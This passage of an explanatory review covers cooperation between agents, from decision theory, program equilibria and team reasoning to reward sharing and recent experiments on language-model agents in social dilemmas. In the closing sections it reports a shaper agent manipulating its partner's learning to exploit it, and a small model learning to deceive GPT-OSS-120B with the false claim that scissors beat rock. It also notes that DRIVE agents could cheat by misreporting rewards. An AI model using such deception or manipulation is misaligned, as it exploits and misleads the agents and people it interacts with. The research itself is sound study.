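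Meulemans and colleagues accept causal reasoning for an agent outside the system it is modelling, whose actions really are interventions. They argue that an embedded agent's deliberation is one of the events in the universe it is trying to predict, so treating its choice as an intervention would throw away evidence about similar agents. They also favour evidential theory for practical reasons, because it opens new routes to cooperation and fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. These reasons make the approach worth studying, but they don't settle what is rational. The convergence theorems don't settle it either, because they assume evidential reasoning.

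The evidential argument is also weaker for partners that are merely similar, because it depends on how much the agent's final choice reveals about the partner beyond what the agent already knows. If an agent has noticed its own inclination to cooperate and already used this to predict its partner, it may learn little more from actually cooperating. It then expects the partner to be about equally likely to cooperate either way, so an evidential agent defects too.

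An agent can even reach the evidential result through a false causal belief. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that considers it possible that its environment copies its moves. When it plays against an agent like itself, the evidence fits this hypothesis, so it may learn to cooperate because it thinks its cooperation causes its partner's.

### Agents that read each other's code

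Programs can avoid this dispute if they can read each other's source code before they act. Suppose each player submits a program with the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Two such programs cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by being the only one to switch programs, so the pair is in equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. A causal theorist can accept it, because a player's choice of program affects what the other program does.

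The rule is fragile, however, because a single extra space in either program's code makes both defect. A more flexible program could run its partner's code and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. To avoid this, a program can cooperate without running its partner's code in a small fraction ε of cases, and simulate and copy its partner in the rest. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating, and every program above it copies that choice. With ε at 5%, this takes 20 runs on average. A program that always defects against this one earns 1 + 2ε, or 1.1, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

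Programs can also use proofs instead of simulations. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues showed in 2014 that two programs can cooperate even if their code differs, provided that each cooperates when it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem in mathematical logic resolves the apparent circularity. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it is provable, each program will find a proof and cooperate, which makes it true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate, and they do.

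Letting programs read each other's code doesn't remove the problem of choosing an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching programs when the other's will defect regardless.

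## Is it better to change what the agents want, or the question they ask?

Which change is better depends on why cooperation fails. In the matching game, making agents care more about each other changes nothing, but agents that ask "what should we do?" both choose the better outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, either change can work, but an agent that has changed may be exploited by a partner that hasn't. Supporters of each remedy think cooperation can fail even when agents' beliefs about each other are as good as they can be.

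### Asking what "we" should do

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed the theory of team reasoning. An individual reasoner asks, "What do I want, and what should I do to get it, given what I expect of my partner?" A team reasoner asks, "What do we want, and what should I do to play my part?" The team reasoner finds the combination of actions that is best for the group and does its share, which in the matching game means playing A. Individual reasoners have no reason to play A, because what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the other is in the same position.

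Changing the agents' goals can't break this circle. As Gold and Colman point out, both agents get the same payoff in every cell of the matching game, so any weighted average of the two payoffs leaves the table unchanged, even for a complete altruist. The level-k agents in the grid had this problem, since they missed the corner even though they valued the team total. A team reasoner would pick the plan worth 40.

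Team reasoners still have to consider whether their partner reasons in the same way. Bacharach's theory includes a probability ω that any given player is a team reasoner, and team reasoners choose the plan with the highest expected payoff for the group. Suppose that everyone else plays B in the matching game. If team reasoners play A, the expected total for a pair is

4ω² + 2(1 − ω)²

If they play B, the total is always 2. Playing A is the better plan when ω is above two-thirds. The same calculation for the other games gives these thresholds:

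| Game | What everyone else does | Team reasoners cooperate if ω is above |
|---|---|---|
| Matching game | Plays B | 2/3 |
| Stag hunt (9, 8, 7, 0) | Hunts hares | 3/4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, 2, 1, 0) | Defects | 0 |

In the matching game, an individual reasoner would switch to A at one third, so the team reasoner is more cautious. This is because its plan covers all team reasoners at once, and if they all play A, they fail to match the people who play B.

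In the prisoner's dilemma, each act of cooperation raises the total payoff by 1 whatever the partner does. Bacharach's team reasoner therefore cooperates even with a partner that is certain to defect, and gets nothing while the partner gets 3. Sugden rejects this and holds that people reason as a team only if they have some assurance that the others will too, and only if everyone benefits. In his later work, a convention can also count as a solution if it gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves alone. (B, B) meets that standard too, so this version no longer singles out the better outcome.

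### Simpler explanations and objections

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a simpler answer, a rule that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone, if there is one. This payoff-dominance principle gives the right answer in the matching game but doesn't explain it. Harsanyi and Selten regarded it as a temporary workaround, and Harsanyi later abandoned it because of Aumann's argument about promises in the stag hunt.

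Level-k reasoning also leads to A if the level-0 player chooses at random. Gold and Colman accept that this may describe how people behave, but they deny that it is rational, for much the same reason they reject the assumption of even odds. Their objection is a weak one against a theory of bounded agents. Level-k reasoning's failure in the grid is a more serious problem.

Team reasoning has problems of its own. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* objects that it abandons a basic assumption of game theory, that players choose what is best by their own preferences. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) argues that the theory is too general, because some team goal can justify any Pareto-optimal outcome. For example, a team that counts Bill's payoff three times as much as Rose's would want Bill to keep his cap and Rose to give hers away, since 3 × 3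 + 0 is more than 3 × 2 + 2. The theory also doesn't tell agents when to think of themselves as a team. Gold and Colman argue that team reasoning is rational for someone who identifies with a group, but doubt that rationality alone can require anyone to identify with one.

### What people choose

The matching game can't show which theory is right, because both team reasoning and level-k reasoning predict A. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) uses a game that separates them. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount, and otherwise each loses the larger of the two. Team reasoners choose 10. But against a partner who chooses at random, choosing 10 loses 8 on average, while choosing 2 or 3 loses only 5.2. The subjects' choices didn't fit the theory that people respond to a random partner. Team reasoning was the most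 common pattern, although some of the variation remained unexplained.

Other games give less consistent results. Suppose players choose between several indistinguishable options worth 10 each and one worth 9, and earn money only if they choose the same option. The 9 is best for the team because it is the only option that players can be sure of matching on. A level-1 player, who expects their partner to choose at random, would choose a 10. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) reports that large majorities chose the 9 in an experiment in Amsterdam, but that people in a similar experiment in Nottingham chose all the options about equally often.

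Faillo and colleagues then tested 18 games and found that neither theory explained how people played in all of them. People were more likely to reason as a team when the best option for the team paid both players more equally than the alternatives. They were less likely to do so when each alternative, taken by itself, looked better for both. In an earlier experiment, 90% of subjects chose the team's best option when it paid 5 to each player and the alternatives paid 6 to one and 5 to the other. Only 7% chose it when it paid 7 and 5 and the alternatives paid 7 and 6.

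*Team reasoning* (Colman and Gold, 2017) reviews further experiments, including two in which people's choices fit team reasoning in general but not the predictions based on ω. The thresholds in the table above are therefore better understood as advice to team reasoners than as a description of how people choose.

### Sharing rewards

Another approach lets agents keep asking "what should I do?" but changes their payoffs. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, studied reward exchange, in which each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

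R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ Rⱼ, summed over all j other than i

The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. A low level means that agents have to share a lot before cooperation becomes worthwhile. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's payoffs after the exchange are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 3(1 − s) |
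| **Agent defects** | 3s | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is a best response when 2 ≥ 3s. If the partner defects, it is a best response when 3(1 − s) ≥ 1. Both conditions give s ≤ 2/3, so each agent has to give away at least a third of its reward. An agent is indifferent when s is exactly 2/3 and strictly prefers to cooperate when s is lower.

The two conditions don't always coincide. If mutual defection paid 1.5 instead of 1, the first would still require s to be at most 2/3, but the second would require it to be at most 1/2. With s at 0.6, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be equilibria. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) shows more generally that the smallest change that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium can leave the agents in a stag hunt. Changing the payoffs can therefore remove the incentive to defect against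 a cooperator but still leave agents defecting because they expect others to defect, which is the problem that team reasoning was meant to solve.

### Measuring the self-interest level

In games that last for many steps, the self-interest level can't be calculated directly from a payoff table. Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents in three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for testing groups of learning agents. They first trained the agents on their own rewards, which often led to selfish habits, then lowered s in stages. Their estimate was the largest value of s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured.

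| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Weight of own reward relative to one other agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 2.5 to 3 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 2 to 2.5 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Not a social dilemma | – |

The levels for the larger groups are much lower mostly because each agent divides what it gives away among six others. The last column shows that agents in all three dilemmas can value their own reward at least twice as much as any one other agent's.

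In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more are left, and never grow back in a patch the agents have picked bare. The group's total was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. In Clean Up, apples depend on a clean river. After the agents exchanged rewards, one of them became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples, and its only reward was its share of what the others picked.

In Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards didn't help. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does well in the long run by eating the kind that rewards everybody. Selfish learners just had trouble discovering that the generous choice also gave them more reward, rather than facing the dilemma that the environment seems to have been designed to create.

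These levels depend on the training method as well as the games. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only ever played alone, the groups learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s. The levels also come from only five training runs per environment. Even with sharing, the seven cooperative agents in Commons Harvest together collected less than one trained agent did by itself.

### Fairness and learned incentives

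Sharing rewards doesn't guarantee that agents share the work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, gave agents a goal that also depends on equality:

U = (α · own^ρ + (1 − α) · other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ at 1, this is a weighted average of the two agents' rewards, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality more. If α and ρ are both 0.5, rewards of 5 and 5 are worth 5, while rewards of 8 and 2 are worth 4.5. In a two-agent version of Clean Up where cleaning failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine of ten training runs. With a plain team reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run, and the pair's total reward was about 40% lower.

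Fixed incentives can stop working when the size of the rewards changes. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called DRIVE. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours its reward. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. If a defector reports 3 to a victim who averages 0, the difference is −3, so the defector ends up with 0 and the victim with 3. This exchange makes cooperation the best choice in any prisoner's dilemma, whatever the scale of the payoffs. In simulations where rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training, DRIVE agents kept cooperating or soon recovered, while other incentive methods often broke down.

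Designers may not know which incentives a group needs. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) had a program learn them from recorded games in which agents harvest apples. They ranked the games by how well the group coped with disruptions, using measures such as inequality and the number of apples left, and trained a reward function to favour the higher-ranked games. Agents exhausted the apples less often when they received a mixture of this reward and their own. The designers still had to decide what counts as a good outcome for the group.

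### Who sets the rewards, and who keeps to them

All these methods need either someone to set the rewards or agents that commit to sharing them. Selfish agents could have a reason to commit. Suppose two agents can sign a contract to split all their rewards equally, and it takes effect only if both sign. An agent loses nothing by signing if its partner refuses, and if both sign, each gets 2 instead of 1. Both refusing is also an equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by signing alone. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits this way, but someone would have to enforce the agreement.

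Without enforcement, a DRIVE agent can cheat by reporting a falsely low average, which reduces its neighbour's reward. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that such reports could undermine cooperation. An agent could also ignore the exchange and learn from its original reward.

Changing an agent's goals instead of its income removes the need for a contract but leaves the agent open to exploitation. With s at one half, it prefers cooperating with a known defector, which it values at 1.5, to defecting, which it values at 1. It then actually receives 0, while the defector receives 3. The always-cooperative agent of Morri and colleagues had the same weakness. In Commons Harvest, an agent collected more with a selfishly trained policy than with a cooperative one, however many others cooperated. Sugden's team reasoners are better protected because they wait for assurance, but they need a way to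 tell which partners reason as they do.

Whether the result is still cooperation among self-interested agents depends on who makes the change. Agents that sign a sharing contract for their own benefit remain self-interested, and their cooperation emerges from a larger game that includes the contract. If a designer imposes the sharing or gives the agents prosocial goals, the cooperation is built in. Such agents still pursue their own preferences, but given those preferences, they no longer face a social dilemma.

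Team reasoning does not change the payoffs. In the matching game, each team reasoner does what is best for itself given what the other does, so a self-interested agent would have no reason to object. But in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, each gives up a point it could have gained by defecting, so they cooperate only if they don't act as self-interested individuals.

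## Do language-model agents cooperate when their interests conflict?

Recent language models almost always defect in a one-round dilemma when told to maximise their own score. They cooperate far more often when the rules give them a selfish reason to, such as a binding contract or more rounds with the same partner. When given no goal, some also cooperate even when it benefits nobody, so strategic reasoning can't explain all of their cooperation.

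### Four dilemmas and six models

In *CoopEval* (April 2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before it answers. They told each model to maximise its own points, and gave the actions neutral labels to make famous games harder to recognise. The models played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
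- In the public goods game, three players can each contribute to a pool, which grows by half before they divide it equally. Each point contributed therefore returns only half a point to the contributor.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5. They do best together if both choose 5, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

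The newer models nearly always defected in all four games, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time.

### Giving selfish models a reason to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that can make cooperation pay:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
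- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round but see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its rule in advance. It could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does.
- **Contracts:** Players can agree to binding payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 1.5 points, cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does.

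The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of the four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium. With repetition, for example, a player facing a grim trigger expects 10 points in total from cooperating and 7 from defecting immediately. But everyone defecting remains an equilibrium too.

In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, a group's average score equals its share of cooperative choices.

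| Mechanism | Average score with an equal mix of models | Average score after selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked best in the equal mix, but they need someone to enforce them. Mediation did worse partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen. The experiment covered more than 50,000 decisions, although each match-up ran only three times.

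Reputation worked poorly because the models didn't reward good records. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when further rounds were less likely, although a strategic player should then care less about its reputation.

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earn the most. At each of 1,000 steps, a model that earns one point more than another becomes about 10% more common relative to it. Without a mechanism, this process removes the more cooperative GPT-4o and lowers everyone's payoffs. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it instead removes models that fail to cooperate when cooperating would earn them more. The models don't learn during the simulation, which includes only these six. A new model trained to exploit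 the others could change the result.

### Contributions that help nobody

In other experiments, models have cooperated without any such reason. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues gave six copies of a model 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each copy could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool held less than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe would destroy everyone's savings with probability p.

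Reaching the target costs each player 20 units on average and leaves them with 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if p is above one half, and contributing has no benefit if p is zero.

The ordinary prompt didn't state a goal. In another version, Huynh and colleagues used more neutral wording and told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average number of units each player contributed.

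| Model | No risk, ordinary prompt | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was nothing to protect. Neutral wording alone made little difference, but Claude and Gemini almost stopped making these wasted contributions when the prompt stated a selfish goal. This helps explain why the models in CoopEval, which had selfish instructions, cooperated so little without a mechanism. It doesn't explain why Grok 4.20 defected in a one-round prisoner's dilemma in another study but kept contributing here. The shared target or the number of players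 may matter too.

Even with a selfish goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini contributed so much at 10% risk, but not why they contributed at zero risk under the ordinary prompt. In a separate test with that prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid more on average at each level of risk, yet their contributions hardly changed.

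Huynh and colleagues also found that selecting models by payoff can reduce cooperation. Everyone in a group faces the same risk, so whoever contributes least earns most. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which often skipped the last contribution. At 90% risk, groups under selection reached the target 47% of the time, versus 76% when each model was equally likely to be chosen. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

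### Does better reasoning help?

Better reasoning seems to make cooperation depend more on the partner and the payoffs, but it doesn't consistently raise or lower the average cooperation rate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), De Melo, Feng and colleagues had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which all reason before answering, cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Their overall averages were between 52% and 57%, compared with 57% for the older Claude 3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

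Rarely cooperating isn't necessarily a good strategy against an extortioner that never adapts. A "harmony game", in which cooperating always earns a player more, was a clearer test. The newer models cooperated every time, while the older ones cooperated only about 60% of the time.

The newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training, so reasoning may not be the cause. They still did better in the harmony game when de Melo and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning. CoopEval offers a closer comparison because it tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Both versions defected without a mechanism and earned similar amounts with repetition or mediation. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect even without reasoning, although earlier studies had attributed selfish play to it.

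Reasoning can also lead models to cooperate in a single round. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues gave nine models a score for how similar their partner was to them. Without the score, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. The six were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B.

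Many models treated the score as the probability that their partner would make the same choice, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. Under these assumptions, cooperating at a score of s earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when the score is above 50%. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that its choice couldn't affect its partner's and always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

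In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and rarely the group's welfare. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated when the similarity score supposedly came from random coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about a partner. So some of the effect comes from the mere claim of similarity.

### Strategy, habit or helpfulness?

A model might cooperate because it has worked out that cooperation serves its interests, because it has picked up the habit from human text, or because its developers trained it to be helpful. These explanations often predict the same behaviour, especially when copies of one model play each other. The model's stated reasons can't settle which explanation is correct, since they may not reflect how it reached its choice.

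One way to test whether cooperation is strategic is to remove its benefit. Contributions at zero risk can't be strategic, and they don't help anyone either. Another test is to replace a regular partner with a series of strangers, so that a player can no longer expect its partner to reciprocate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that this change lowered human cooperation from 56.1% to 28.5%. Gemma's fell only from 93% to 88%, Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28% to 50%, so these models' cooperation looks more like habit than strategy.

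A known last round offers a similar test. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the twentieth and last round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, and Gemini 3 took the partner's reputation into account. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) also found that Anthropic's leading models mostly cooperated in the last round, whereas people typically cooperate then only 10–20% of the time. The paper attributes this to values instilled in training, but the models could also have learned last-round cooperation from human text.

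To separate those two explanations, researchers can compare a model before and after its training as an instruction-following assistant. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (April 2026) did this with Llama-3-8B by measuring which action the model favoured at each stage of its internal processing. Before the training, the model strongly favoured cooperation through the last stage. Afterwards, it shifted back towards defection at that stage, so the training had restrained the tendency to cooperate rather than created it.

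In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (October 2026) compared text-only models with versions given further training, across seven model families and seven dilemmas. The models with further training cooperated less when they could see more past rounds, and this decline was usually steeper than in the text-only versions. With a long history, they also cooperated less than the text-only versions on average. Their cooperation fell more sharply as it meant giving up more of their own payoff, which suggests that the training made them more sensitive to payoffs. In these models, habits from text explain more of the cooperation than training to be helpful does. The same may not be true of Claude, since outsiders can't test its text-only version.

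### Training models against each other

Unlike selection, which only changes how common each model is, training can change how a model behaves. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (November 2025), researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves and rewarded each agent for its own payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models at first earned more than mutual defection would have given them, but they defected more as training continued.

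An agent that can shape its partner's learning may do even more harm. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, October 2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The partner learned after every 20 rounds. The shaper learned only after five such blocks and kept a running count of past outcomes, so it could discover how its behaviour changed what the partner learned. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

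| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner kept cooperating while the shaper almost always defected, so the partner earned far less than the 1 point it would have received from mutual defection. In the stag hunt, shaping helped both agents, because the shaper gained by leading its partner to the better equilibrium. In the last game, the shaper received 6 points instead of 3 for mutual cooperation and taught its partner to cooperate. What the partner learned depended on the shaper's incentives. The experiment used one small model that could choose only between two actions,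 and a partner that kept learning from its games with the shaper.

Models that have stopped learning can also be exploited. *Learning Robust Social Strategies* includes a game in which two players divide coins after exchanging messages. Each player has a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand. A small model was trained against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort, and it learned to claim that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and lost coins.

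The researchers then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with the shaping method Advantage Alignment. In the coin game, two such agents earned about 42 points each per round, compared with 27.5 for two selfishly trained agents. When an Advantage Alignment agent played a selfish agent, it earned 26 points and the selfish agent earned 30. An agent trained to maximise the group's total earned only 17.5 points against a selfish agent, which earned 51. A new selfish learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because exploiting that agent earned fewer points than cooperating with it.

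The training isn't yet reliable, though. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in selfish play, and training broke down in all three attempts to use the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B.
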